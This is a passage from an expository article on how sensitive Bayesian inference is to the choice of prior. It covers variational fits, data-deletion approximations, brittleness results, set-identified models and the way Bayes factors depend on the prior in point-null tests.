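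The split also gives each parameter's share of the total. Odnoblyudova and colleagues call the prior on the noise level the dominant contribution, at about 16%, followed by the two most recent lags at 14.4% and 14.0%. But equal shares among the seven parameters would be 14.3% each, so the differences are small. The worst prior also had little visible effect on the model's predictions.

Other distances are harder than FD to estimate from draws. In tests with normal distributions, Odnoblyudova and colleagues estimated the Kullback-Leibler divergence by first reconstructing both densities. With 25 or 100 parameters, the estimates did not converge within 5,000 draws. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of draws. The computing time for FD grows in proportion to the number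 of draws, and its error shrinks with the square root of that number in any dimension.

FD's main weakness is that its value depends on the units of θ. If the analyst records θ in centimetres instead of metres, every slope shrinks by a factor of 100 and FD by a factor of 10,000, although nothing about the inference has changed. Total variation and the Fisher-Rao distance do not have this problem. When parameters have different units, even the ranking of their shares of FD depends on the choice of units. Odnoblyudova and colleagues suggest keeping the scale used in the simulation, and otherwise comparing classes with one another instead of interpreting single values.

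The scale mattered more in their last experiment, on a simulator of radio signals with four parameters and independent uniform priors. They added a prior correlation, ranging up to 0.2, between two parameters that are probably physically related. On the original scale, FD rose, fell and rose again with the correlation. An analyst who had tried only −0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.14 would have picked 0.05 as the worst case and missed the true one, 0.2. But FD is not a valid divergence on that scale, because the new priors are too steep near the limits of the uniform distributions. After they transformed the parameters to a normal scale, FD was valid, nearly convex and largest at the end of the range. The search took about 0.7 seconds, compared with 180 seconds for the posterior draws.

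FD also works poorly when the posterior has well-separated peaks. Suppose a posterior has two distant peaks of equal size, and a new prior makes one nine times as probable as the other. The slopes change only in the gap between the peaks, where there are almost no draws, so FD is close to zero even though the probabilities have gone from 50:50 to 90:10. Importance weighting works well here because the draws cover both peaks and the weights are 9 in one and 1 in the other.

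### Removing observations without refitting

The posterior covariance identity applies to the data as well as to the prior. Each observation's log-likelihood can be given a weight, equal to 1 in the ordinary analysis. The posterior mean of a quantity then changes with an observation's weight at a rate equal to the posterior covariance between that quantity and the observation's log-likelihood. Deleting an observation sets its weight to 0, so the predicted effect is minus this covariance. Ohkubo and Iba built the R package poscosea on this idea. It needs only the posterior draws, which can come from any simulation software, and the log-likelihood of each observation at each draw.

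Suppose the running example's instrument gives 100 measurements, of which 99 average 1.5 and one is 6. Deleting the outlier lowers the posterior mean by 0.0449, and the covariance predicts 0.0444. With only a single measurement of 1.5, the covariance predicts that deleting it lowers the mean by 0.33, but the mean actually returns to the prior's 0, a drop of 1. Like other approximations based on derivatives, this one is accurate when each change is small relative to the full dataset.

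Ohkubo and Iba compared the predictions with refits in 100 simulated data sets for each of three sample sizes. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was about 0.98. Agreement was weaker for models of animal abundance in which the true number at each site is unknown, perhaps because the posterior draws were noisier.

The same covariances approximate the bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on data sets resampled from the original to see how much the estimate varies. An observation that appears three times in a resampled data set gets weight 3. In simulations where the fitted model ignored some of the variation in the data, the 95% credible intervals contained the true value 65% to 68% of the time, while the approximate bootstrap intervals contained it 91% to 95% of the time. For the Swiss bird survey, with 263 sites, 5,000 refits would have taken about 250 days, and the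 approximation took about a minute. The 95% credible interval for the national population ran from 563,000 to 792,000, and the approximate bootstrap interval ran from 428,000 to 900,000. Most sites hardly affected the estimate, but deleting any one of five sites changed it by 4% to 6%.

None of this measures sensitivity to the prior, which Ohkubo and Iba leave to future work. The bootstrap changes the data but keeps the prior fixed, so if an informative prior has pulled the estimate away from the truth, it pulls the resampled estimates the same way. Ohkubo and Iba warn that the intervals may then be in the wrong place. Extending the package to priors would need little new theory, since the log prior can replace an observation's log-likelihood in the covariance.

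### Variational fits

For very large models, even one simulation may take too long. Variational inference replaces it with an optimisation. The analyst picks a family of simple distributions and finds the member q that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to the posterior. The most common choice, the mean-field family, treats the unknowns as independent. It often gives good posterior means, but it typically understates the variances and leaves out the correlations.

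This matters for sensitivity analysis because the covariance identity needs correct covariances. Suppose the instrument in the running example measures the sum of two unknowns, θ₁ and θ₂, each with the base prior, and reads 1.5. Each unknown has a posterior mean of 0.6 and a variance of 1.2, and their covariance is −0.8. The mean-field fit also gives means of 0.6, but it gives variances of 0.67 and a covariance of 0. If the analyst raises the prior mean of θ₁ slightly, the posterior means change at the following rates.

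| Method | Rate for θ₁ | Rate for θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Covariances within the mean-field fit | 0.33 | 0 |
| Linear response | 0.60 | −0.40 |

The second row hides almost half of the sensitivity of θ₁ and all of the sensitivity of θ₂. Giordano and colleagues avoid this by differentiating the optimum itself, a method known in physics as linear response. In the example, the means m₁ and m₂ of the mean-field fit satisfy

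m₁ = (1.5 + μ/2 − m₂)/1.5 and m₂ = (1.5 − m₁)/1.5,

where μ is the prior mean of θ₁. Differentiating both equations with respect to μ and solving them gives 0.60 and −0.40. In general, the optimal parameters η of the fit are those at which the slope of the divergence is zero. Differentiating that condition gives a set of linear equations,

H (dη/dα) = f,

where α is the hyperparameter, H the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to η, and f the rate at which a change in α shifts the slope, with its sign reversed. The analyst solves the equations once for each hyperparameter and never refits the model.

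The method can also compute covariances from sensitivities. If the analyst adds a small multiple of θ₁ to the log posterior, the posterior means of θ₁ and θ₂ change at rates equal to the posterior variance of θ₁ and its covariance with θ₂. Linear response therefore recovers the variance of 1.2 and the covariance of −0.8 that the mean-field fit lost. In experiments by Giordano and colleagues, these covariances closely matched those from simulation and took less than a tenth of the time to compute.

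In 2023 Giordano and colleagues examined sensitivity to the stick-breaking prior, a prior for models with an unlimited number of clusters. It divides a total probability of 1 among the clusters by repeatedly breaking off a share of what remains. The uncertain input is the distribution of the break points, a whole function rather than just a hyperparameter. Sugasawa lists their work among efficient methods that suit only particular kinds of model.

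### Does the approximation hide or create sensitivity?

Linear response gives the exact derivative of the fit's means. As *Robust Inference with Variational Bayes* points out, this derivative matches the true sensitivity only to the extent that those means are good estimates of the true posterior means. They must be accurate for slightly altered priors as well as for the base prior. In the two-unknown example, the fit's means are exact for every prior mean, so the derivatives are too.

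Sensitivity estimates from a variational fit can be badly wrong when the posterior has two peaks. Suppose the peaks are at −5 and 5, each with variance 1 and half the probability. The posterior variance is 26, so adding a small multiple t of θ to the log prior moves the posterior mean at a rate of 26, mostly by shifting probability from one peak to the other. A normal variational fit settles on one peak and its mean moves at a rate of 1, so it misses nearly all of the sensitivity. The fit can also show sensitivity that doesn't exist. If it sits on the left peak and a change of prior makes the right one slightly more probable, a thorough optimiser moves the fitted mean from −5 to 5, while the true posterior mean changes smoothly.

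Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, prove that such jumps can't occur when the log posterior is curved downwards by at least some k > 0 everywhere, which excludes several peaks. The mean-field fit is then unique. If the prior changes, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new fits is at most

√(E‖∇ log π0 − ∇ log π*‖²) / k,

where the average is over either of the two fits. This is the bound that Odnoblyudova and colleagues use for exact posteriors, with the mean-field fit in place of the posterior. The analyst can estimate it by drawing from the fit they already have. The formula has no separate factor for the number of unknowns, although the difference in slopes usually grows as unknowns are added. In the two-unknown example k is 0.5, and raising the prior mean of θ₁ from 0 to 1 changes one slope by 0.5. The bound is 1, and the fit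 moves by 0.72.

Sheng and colleagues also show that the fit changes smoothly with the prior, so an analyst can correct an existing fit for a small change of prior without recomputing it. They extend the bound to contaminated priors if the contaminated posterior keeps its downward curvature. This condition excludes the narrow spikes that produced the worst cases for the ε-contamination class, since a spike away from the main peak usually gives the posterior a second peak.

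These theorems limit how much sensitivity the approximation can create, but they set no minimum on how much the fit must move, so it can still miss changes in the posterior. In the two-unknown example, doubling the prior variance of θ₂ raises the true posterior variance of θ₁ from 1.2 to 1.43, because a vaguer prior on θ₂ makes it harder to tell how much of the sum comes from θ₁. The mean-field variance of θ₁ stays at 0.67.

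The approximation also has error when the fit is stable. For linear regression, Sheng and colleagues give a bound on the total error that has two parts. One depends on how far the estimated noise level is from the true one, and the other comes from treating the coefficients as independent. A better noise estimate shrinks only the first part. In the two-unknown example, the Wasserstein distance between the mean-field fit and the true posterior is 0.63, almost as much as the fit moves when the prior mean of θ₁ changes by one unit.

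## Does more data make the choice of prior irrelevant?

In the running example, more data weakens the prior quickly. If the analyst takes n measurements with average x̄, the posterior mean is

x̄ × 2n/(2n + 1).

The prior mean of 0 therefore has a weight of 1/(2n + 1), which is a third after one measurement, about 5% after ten and 0.5% after 100. The posterior standard deviation shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so the prior's effect on the posterior mean soon becomes small compared with the remaining uncertainty.

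Even a severe disagreement between estimates can fade with more data. The normal and Cauchy priors that fitted the same expert's statements gave estimates almost three units apart for a measurement of 10, but the estimates converge if further measurements also average 10.

| Measurements | Gap between the two posterior means | Posterior standard deviation, normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.93 | 0.83 |
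| 100 | 0.043 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |

### Conditions for agreement

In 1963, Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage worked out when an analyst can safely replace a prior with a flat one, and called the principle stable estimation. It applies when some region B contains nearly all of the likelihood, and the prior density is almost constant inside B and not enormously higher outside it. Suppose the total likelihood outside B is at most α times the total inside, the prior density varies by a factor of at most 1 + β within B, and it nowhere exceeds k times its lowest value in B. Then at every point of B, the ratio of the posterior density to the density that a flat prior on B would give is between 1/(1 + β + kα) and 1 + β.

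In the running example, with 100 measurements averaging 1.5, B could be the region within four standard errors of the average, from 1.1 to 1.9. The base prior's density varies by a factor of 1.8 across this region, so the guarantee is weak. With 10,000 measurements and the same average, the region runs from 1.46 to 1.54 and the density varies by 6%, so the flat prior is a good substitute for the base prior. The analyst can check these conditions on the data in hand, without relying on a limiting result.

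According to the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, as the number of observations grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution that does not depend on the prior. This distribution is centred on the best-fitting parameter value, and its variance depends on the model and the number of observations. The theorem holds if the model has a fixed number of parameters, some parameter value matches the process that produced the data, the likelihood is smooth, and the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every parameter value.

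When the model is misspecified, analysts with different priors can still converge on the same answer, but it may be wrong. Owhadi and Scovel consider a normal model with unknown mean and standard deviation. With enough data, every reasonable prior leads to the normal distribution with the true mean and standard deviation. It gives an observation six or more standard deviations from the mean a probability of about 2 in a billion, but the true probability can be as high as 1/36, about 14 million times greater. They concede that anyone would notice such an extreme departure from the normal shape, but moderately heavy tails are hard to detect and can still make rare events much more common than the model predicts.

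A third result concerns two people who watch the same stream of data and assign probabilities P and Q to its possible futures. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, then the two people's forecasts of the entire future converge, except on data streams to which Q gives probability zero. If the condition holds in both directions, the forecasts also converge with probability one under P. The condition fails if one person is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the other is certain of 70%, so no data will change either forecast.

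QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic who expects heads about 11% of the time and an optimist who expects it about 89% of the time. The coin lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, their probabilities of heads on the next flip differ by only 0.01, but their posteriors for the coin's bias still differ by 0.23 in total variation, down from 0.99. It would take about 14,000 flips to bring this difference below 0.05.

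The Blackwell-Dubins theorem does not cover this simulation, because it allows exceptions of probability zero. Both people spread their prior smoothly over all possible biases, so each gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%. The theorem shows that people should expect to agree, given their own priors, which is weaker than a guarantee that they will agree whatever the truth is. QuantEcon relies on the Bernstein-von Mises theorem instead.

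### Parameters the data cannot separate

Suppose the instrument measures only the sum of two unknowns, θ₁ and θ₂, as in the example used for variational fits. However many readings the analyst takes, they reveal only the sum s. If the priors are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variances τ₁² and τ₂², the posterior mean of θ₁ converges to

s × τ₁² / (τ₁² + τ₂²).

With s = 1.5 and τ₁² = τ₂² = 2, the posterior mean of θ₁ tends to 0.75. Raising only τ₁² to 8 changes this limit to 1.2, and raising only τ₂² to 8 changes it to 0.3. When both variances are 2, the posterior standard deviation of θ₁ falls from 1.10 after one reading to 1.00 after infinitely many. A narrow prior on θ₁ would produce a narrow posterior, and no amount of data could show that the prior was wrong.

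Econometricians call such a parameter set-identified, because even unlimited data would only narrow it to a set of values, the identified set. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, split the prior into a prior for what the data can reveal, here the sum, and a conditional prior, which describes how θ₁ is distributed for each value of the sum. The likelihood is the same for every pair with the same sum, so Bayes' rule never changes the conditional prior.

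They keep a single prior for the sum, because that prior's influence fades with more data, and allow every possible conditional prior given the sum. Two rules then give the bounds on the posterior probability that the parameter lies in a set D.

- The lower bound is the posterior probability that D contains the whole identified set.
- The upper bound is the posterior probability that D contains at least one point of the identified set.

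To compute them, the analyst draws values of the sum from its posterior and finds the identified set for each value. For a single parameter, the posterior means range from the average lower end of the identified set to its average upper end.

If the two unknowns can take any value, the identified set for θ₁ is the whole real line, so the bounds are uninformative. If neither can be negative, θ₁ must lie between 0 and the sum. With 100 readings averaging 1.5 and a nearly flat prior for the sum, the posterior mean of θ₁ can be anything from 0 to 1.5. The shortest interval with at least 95% probability under every prior in the class runs from 0 to 1.66. The excess over 1.5 comes from the remaining uncertainty about the sum and disappears with more readings.

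The extra precision of a single-prior answer comes from the prior. If θ₁ is uniform between 0 and the sum, the 95% credible interval approaches 0.04 to 1.46. If the analyst believes that θ₁ makes up about 90% of the sum, give or take 3 percentage points, it approaches 1.25 to 1.43. Giacomini and Kitagawa suggest reporting how much narrower the single-prior interval is than the robust one, to show how much the unrevisable prior contributes. In their application to monetary policy, every robust 90% interval contained zero. Restrictions on the signs of the effects provided little information, so the usual Bayesian results depended largely on the conditional prior. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* recommends reporting robust results alongside the standard Bayesian ones for such models.

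The class includes conditional priors that put all their probability on one end of the identified set, which few analysts would hold. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* describes a narrower class, which admits only conditional priors whose relative entropy from a benchmark is within a chosen limit. If the benchmark is uniform and the limit is 0.1, the posterior mean of θ₁ ranges from about 0.56 to 0.94 instead of 0 to 1.5. More readings do not shrink this range either, and the analyst has to justify the limit of 0.1 without help from the data. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) favors the full class for choosing between policies, because using that class removes all dependence on the conditional prior.

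### Priors that exclude the truth

If a value has zero prior density, its posterior density is also zero, whatever the data. Suppose the analyst's prior is uniform between −1 and 1, and 100 measurements average 1.5. The posterior concentrates just below 1, with mean 0.98 and standard deviation 0.02. A flat prior without limits would give a standard deviation of 0.10, so the limited prior produces an estimate that is badly wrong and appears five times as precise.

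The remedy is to give no possibility a prior probability of zero, a principle Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule. If the analyst had put a probability of one in a million on the running example's base prior and the rest on the uniform one, the base prior would have become the more probable of the two after about 100 measurements. After 200, the odds in its favour would be several hundred thousand to one.

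When the model has infinitely many parameters, following Cromwell's rule does not guarantee that the posterior settles on the true value. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed this in 1986 for the simple problem of estimating a location θ from measurements whose errors have an unknown distribution. Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025) return to the example in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors Under Prior Misspecification*. The prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The prior for the error distribution is a Dirichlet process, a standard way of drawing a random distribution, centred on the Cauchy distribution. The true value of θ is 0, and the true errors are symmetric about 0 and most concentrated there. For some such error distributions, the posterior never settles at 0 but swings between two wrong values, γ and −γ, however much data arrives.

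This happens because the Dirichlet process produces distributions that consist of isolated spikes, and when no two measurements coincide, the posterior for θ is the same as if the errors were known to follow the Cauchy distribution. Suppose that 10% of the errors lie very close to 0 and the other 90% are split equally between values close to 3 and −3. The density can still be highest at 0 if the central peak is narrow. But a Cauchy distribution centred near 2.7 or −2.7 fits these errors better than one centred at 0, because it is close to one of the large groups and its flat tails still give the other a reasonable density. Chance differences in the sizes of the two groups determine which side the posterior favours.

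In a published comment on Diaconis and Freedman's *Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, Andrew Barron argued that the Dirichlet process is a poor prior for this problem because it makes the data exponentially less probable than an ordinary model would. Lorraine Schwartz had shown in 1965 that the posterior converges to the truth if the prior gives positive probability to the distributions within any given relative entropy of the truth, however small. The Dirichlet process fails this condition because it produces only distributions made of spikes, which are infinitely far from any smooth distribution in relative entropy. Other priors meet the condition, so the example is not an argument against large models in general. It does show that a prior can appear to allow for a wide range of distributions and still keep the posterior from converging to the truth, and that an analyst may need a theorem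 to detect this.

### Classes that are too large

So far the prior has stayed fixed as the data grew. An analyst who reports a range over a class of priors needs the conclusion to hold for whichever prior in the class is worst at each sample size. In the running example, with measurements averaging 1.5 and any 10% contamination allowed, the lower bound on the posterior probability of the 95% credible interval falls from 0.82 with one measurement to 0.19 with 10,000 and about 0.02 with a million.

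The bound depends on how much better the worst contamination explains the data than the base prior does. As n grows, the base prior's marginal likelihood for the average approaches the prior density at 1.5, which is 0.16. Meanwhile, the likelihood narrows and its peak grows like √n. The edge of the interval is always about two standard errors from the average, where the likelihood is about 15% of its peak. At n = 10,000, the likelihood at the edge is 5.9, or 37 times the base prior's 0.16. A contamination concentrated just outside the edge has prior odds of 1 to 9 against the base prior, so its posterior odds are about 4 to 1, and all of its probability lies outside the interval.

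Stable estimation excludes such a prior, because the spike lies inside B, where the prior density must be almost constant. The spike must also be in exactly the right place, 1.5195. If the average had been 1.4, the same spike would have been 12 standard errors away and would have made no difference.

The interval shrinks as the sample grows, so the question also changes. For a fixed question, the choice of prior within the class eventually matters little. The posterior probability that θ exceeds 1 ranges from 0.40 to 0.61 after one measurement, but after 100 it is at least 0.99999 under every 10% contamination. If the contamination must have a single peak at 0, the choice matters little even for the interval, where the lower bound at n = 10,000 is then 0.94.

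Choosing a different interval does not help much. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, rank parameter values by the ratio of posterior to prior density and form a region from the highest-ranked ones. They prove that, among regions with the same posterior probability of at least one half, this region's posterior probability varies least when the prior is contaminated. For one measurement of 1.5, the region runs from −0.36 to 3.36 and the lower bound on its posterior probability is 0.91, compared with 0.82 for the usual interval. For 10,000 measurements, the two regions almost coincide and both lower bounds are about 0.19, which illustrates the paper's point that the least sensitive region can still be very sensitive to the prior.

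### Brittleness

Owhadi and Scovel argue that Bayesian inference is "brittle", meaning that arbitrarily small changes to the model or prior can produce any conclusion. They treat the whole distribution that generates the data as the unknown. A parametric model and its prior then form a single prior over distributions, so changing the likelihood counts as changing the prior.

In their first theorem, the analyst may replace each distribution in the model with any other within a distance α. The distance is either total variation or the Prokhorov metric, which also counts two distributions as close if one is a slightly shifted copy of the other. The only substantial condition is that short intervals of data values have small probability under every parameter value. Then, for any α above zero, if the data are precise enough, such replacements can make the posterior value of any quantity of interest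 as low as its lowest value in the original model, or as high as its highest. The required precision does not depend on the number of observations.

In the running example, suppose the instrument records two decimal places and shows 1.50. That reading has a probability of at most 0.004 for any θ. Now suppose the model is changed so that the instrument shows 1.50 only when θ is above 5, with the lost probability spread over the other readings. No distribution in the model moves by more than 0.004 in total variation, but the posterior mean jumps from 1 to about 5.2. Further readings do not undo this, because a single reading of 1.50 rules out every θ below 5.

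Models with few possible outcomes are safe from such changes. Owhadi and Scovel describe a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads. If someone draws a coin and gets ten heads in ten flips, the probability that it is that coin is 0.91. Miscounting the coins by two, or treating slightly biased coins as fair, changes this probability very little. Each flip of a fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2, so a change of 0.004 cannot make heads impossible.

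The second theorem concerns classes of priors that fix finitely many features and leave the rest free. For example, the quantity of interest might be the mean of a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Even if the analyst specifies a prior for the first k moments, including the mean, the posterior expectation of the mean can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 when the data are numerous and precise enough. The prior for the moments does not determine how probable the observed data are for each value of the mean, so the worst prior can make the data almost impossible unless the mean is extreme.

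*Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) shows how precise the data must be. For one observation known to within δ, the largest possible posterior expectation of the mean is at least

1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1)).

For the formula to guarantee a value of 0.9, δ must be about one millionth if the class fixes one moment and about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ if it fixes two. Brittleness may begin at coarser precision, but Owhadi and Scovel suggest that it disappears for data of a given precision once the class fixes enough moments.

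They answer two objections. The first is that the worst priors depend on the data. They reply that this is true of every worst prior in robust Bayesian analysis, so accepting the objection would mean rejecting the whole field. The second is that these priors look unrealistic and give the observed data a tiny probability. To test this, they require every distribution in the class to give the data a probability within a factor c of a reference value. In an example where the largest prior value is 0.5, the largest posterior value is 1/(1 + 1/c²), which is 0.8 for c = 2 and 0.99 for c = 10. For c = 1 it stays at 0.5, but then every distribution explains the data equally well, so no one can learn from the data. If the probability of each data point may differ from its reference value by a factor of up to 1.1, the largest posterior value is 0.87 for 10 data points and above 0.999 for 50.

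The first reply is weaker than it seems. A worst prior that depends on the data can still be one that somebody might have held beforehand, such as a prior with a slightly larger variance, but nobody would believe that an instrument avoids the reading 1.50 unless θ is above 5. The second reply is stronger, since small errors in a model do accumulate over many observations. But the worst case needs every error to favour the same conclusion, so the densities must rise or dip at each observed point. Requiring the densities to be smooth on a scale wider than the gaps between the data points would exclude this.

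A stricter measure of closeness, such as relative entropy, also helps when there are many data. Suppose the altered instrument shows 1.50 a billion times less often than the original for θ below 5, instead of never. After one reading of 1.50, the posterior still moves above 5. After ten readings that average 1.5, only one of them exactly 1.50, the posterior is back near 1.5, because the other nine are far too improbable for any θ above 5. The altered model's relative entropy from the original is infinite if the reading never occurs for θ below 5, but at most 0.08 if it is a billion times rarer. Owhadi and Scovel accept that closeness in relative entropy ensures a weaker kind of robustness, which concerns how posteriors behave across the data sets that could arise rather than for the worst one.

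They also give an example that does not depend on a strange prior. If the model leaves out the truth, adding a tiny share of prior probability near the truth changes where the posterior ends up. The one chance in a million that corrected the uniform prior works this way. The two priors differ by at most a millionth in total variation, but with enough data one posterior settles at 1 and the other at 1.5. This sensitivity allows the analyst to learn, so a rule against it would also prevent the correction.

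### Replacing the penalty for leaving the prior

Another response is to change Bayes' rule so that even a badly wrong prior loses its influence. The ordinary posterior is the distribution q that minimises

n × (average loss under q) + (Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to the prior),

where the loss is the negative log-likelihood per observation. The divergence is infinite if q puts probability where the prior has none, which is why the uniform prior between −1 and 1 could never give way. Generalised variational inference lets the analyst choose another loss, another divergence and a restricted family for q. Mildner and colleagues study divergences that cannot exceed some number M, such as total variation, which is at most 1. The penalty for abandoning the prior is then limited, while the cost of fitting the data badly grows with n.

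They prove that, under conditions on the loss, the new posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameter values whatever the prior. The excess loss shrinks at a rate just slower than 1/n. In the running example the loss grows with the square of the error in θ, so the error shrinks at the familiar rate of about 1/√n. The theorem covers models with infinitely many parameters, and in Diaconis and Freedman's location problem the new posterior concentrates at the true value of 0.

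These guarantees are stronger than those of sensitivity analysis because they cover every prior, not only those near a base prior. But they cover only where the posterior ends up, and its spread can be misleading. When the divergence is total variation and q is unrestricted, the uniform prior and more than eight measurements averaging 1.5 give a minimiser that puts all its probability on exactly 1.5. With the sensible base prior and 100 measurements, it puts 95% there, although the standard error is still 0.1. Mildner and colleagues suggest increasing the weight of the penalty in proportion to √n to prevent such overconfidence. With a weight of √n, the minimiser for 100 measurements still puts 86% of its probability on 1.5, so an analyst who needs a credible interval would have to choose a larger weight or a different divergence.

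A bounded divergence also does not help with parameters that the data cannot separate. When the instrument measures only θ₁ + θ₂, every pair with the same sum fits equally well, and the theorem guarantees only that the posterior concentrates on the line of pairs with the best-fitting sum. Under total variation, all distributions that lie entirely on that line have the same maximum penalty, so the method does not give a single answer for θ₁.

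## Why do hypothesis tests depend on the prior more than estimates do?

With enough data, most priors lead to almost the same estimate of θ. But the odds that θ is exactly zero can still differ between those priors by a factor that does not shrink as data accumulate.

Under a point null hypothesis, θ equals a single value, here 0. Under the alternative, θ could be anything else, so the analyst needs a prior for it. The Bayes factor is the marginal likelihood under the null divided by the marginal likelihood under the alternative. A value above 1 favours the null, and multiplying the Bayes factor by the prior odds of the null gives the posterior odds.

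Suppose the alternative's prior is normal with mean 0 and variance τ², and n measurements with error variance σ² have average x̄. Under the null, x̄ is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²/n. Under the alternative, its variance is σ²/n + τ². Dividing the first density by the second gives

B = √(1 + r) × exp(−(z²/2) × r/(1 + r)).

Here z = x̄√n/σ is the number of standard errors between the average and 0, and r = nτ²/σ² is the prior variance divided by the squared standard error. In the running example z = 1.5 and r = 2, so B = 0.82, which barely favours the alternative.

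At z = 1.96, a conventional two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.05, which is the probability of data at least this far from the null value if the null is true. The Bayes factor for the same data depends heavily on r.

| r | Posterior mean under the alternative, in standard errors | Bayes factor for the null | Probability of the null, starting from 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
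| 100 | 1.94 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1.96 | 14.7 | 0.94 |

Going from r = 100 to r = 10,000 moves the estimate by 1% and multiplies the Bayes factor by almost ten.

### The Lindley-Bartlett effect

At r = 10,000, the prior's standard deviation is 100 standard errors, and only 1.6% of its probability lies within two standard errors of the measured average, compared with 52% at r = 1. A wide prior lowers the alternative's marginal likelihood by spreading probability over values that the data rule out. The null avoids this loss because it puts all its probability on one value.

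In estimation, under the conditions for stable estimation, the prior's height near the data cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule. In a test, the height enters only the alternative's marginal likelihood. If g is the alternative's prior density, the Bayes factor B in favor of the null is roughly p(x̄ | 0)/g(x̄), so doubling the prior's width halves g(x̄) and doubles B.

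*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) traces the argument to Harold Jeffreys in the 1930s and to a 1957 paper by Dennis Lindley. Lindley kept z fixed and let n grow. Since r grows with n, B eventually favours the null by an arbitrarily large margin, however small the p-value. M. S. Bartlett replied the same year that Lindley had left out the width of the alternative's prior, and that this width makes the null's posterior probability "much more arbitrary".

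A Bayes factor and a credible interval from the same prior can therefore lead to different conclusions. With z = 2.5 and r = 10,000, the 95% interval runs from 0.54 to 4.46 standard errors and excludes 0, but the Bayes factor is 4.4 in favour of the null. The interval shows where θ is likely to lie if the alternative is true, while the Bayes factor also depends on how well the alternative predicted the data.

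A flat prior over the whole real line is the extreme case. Its total probability is infinite, so its height is arbitrary. That height cancels in estimation but multiplies the Bayes factor. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) treats this difficulty and the conflict with p-values as the paradox's two lessons.

More data does not remove the dependence on the prior, but the dependence often stops affecting the conclusion. Suppose two analysts use prior variances of 2 and 200 in the running example. If ten measurements average 1.5, their Bayes factors for the null are about 1/9,800 and 1/1,700, so both reject it. The ratio between these Bayes factors stays near 5.7 as measurements are added, if the average remains 1.5. If 100 measurements average 0, the Bayes factors are 14 and 141, so the analysts disagree tenfold about how strongly the data support the null.

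### Can the prior reverse the verdict?

When z is above 1, B starts at 1 for r = 0, falls to a minimum at r = z² − 1, and then rises without limit. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, calls the point where it crosses 1 again the flip point. It solves

(1 + r) ln(1 + r) = z² r,

which gives r = 41.58 at z = 1.96. Any result with a two-sided p-value below 0.05 therefore favours the alternative under some normal priors and the null under others. In Lovric's example, 50 observations with σ = 1 give z = 2. A prior standard deviation of 0.8 gives B = 0.83, and one of 1.5 gives 1.47.

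Both values are so close to 1 that neither analyst has learned much, so the reversal is less dramatic than the word "paradox" suggests. Another of Lovric's examples is more serious. For a trial with 5,000 observations and z = 1.96, B is 0.62 when the prior standard deviation is 0.05, 7.3 when it is 0.707, and 20.7 when it is 2.

In *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026) defend the dependence in principle. They regard the prior as part of the hypothesis, so changing the prior changes the question and should change the answer. This is convincing when a theory predicts the likely size of the effect, but less so when the prior's width is a software default, as it often is. For z = 2 and n = 50, Lovric finds that a common default, a Cauchy prior with scale 0.707, gives a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1.

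### Bounds that hold for every prior

A class of priors can still support a firm conclusion. The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published two papers on this subject in its March 1987 issue. *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, by James Berger and Thomas Sellke, covers point nulls, and *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, by George Casella and Roger Berger, covers one-sided hypotheses.

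The alternative's marginal likelihood is an average of the likelihood over the prior, so it cannot exceed the likelihood's peak. The Bayes factor for the null is therefore at least exp(−z²/2), whatever the prior. Edwards, Lindman and Savage derived this bound in 1963. They also showed that for normal priors centred on the null, the bound is √e × z × exp(−z²/2) when z is above 1. Berger and Sellke added bounds for classes of priors in between. The table gives the smallest possible values, starting from even odds.

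| Priors allowed under the alternative | Bayes factor, z = 1.96 | Probability of null, z = 1.96 (p = 0.05) | Probability of null, z = 2.58 (p = 0.01) | Probability of null, z = 3.29 (p = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.035 | 0.0044 |
| Symmetric about the null | 0.293 | 0.227 | 0.068 | 0.0088 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.109 | 0.018 |
| Normal, centred on the null | 0.473 | 0.321 | 0.133 | 0.024 |

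The prior that attains the first bound puts all its probability on the measured average. This prior is absurd, but that strengthens the conclusion, because even the prior least favorable to the null leaves it a probability of 0.128. Berger and Sellke calculate that, with a symmetric prior and z = 1.96, an analyst would have to give the null an initial probability of only 0.15 to bring it down to 0.05.

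Berger and Sellke attribute most of the gap between the p-value and the posterior probability to the data each one uses. The p-value uses the event that z is at least 1.96 in either direction, while Bayes' rule uses the observed z. If an analyst knew only that this event had occurred, the smallest possible probability of the null would be 0.05/1.05, or 0.048. Berger and Sellke imagine an astronomer who reviews many old tests, half of them with true nulls, and selects those with z between 1.96 and 2. At least 22% of the nulls in that group would be true.

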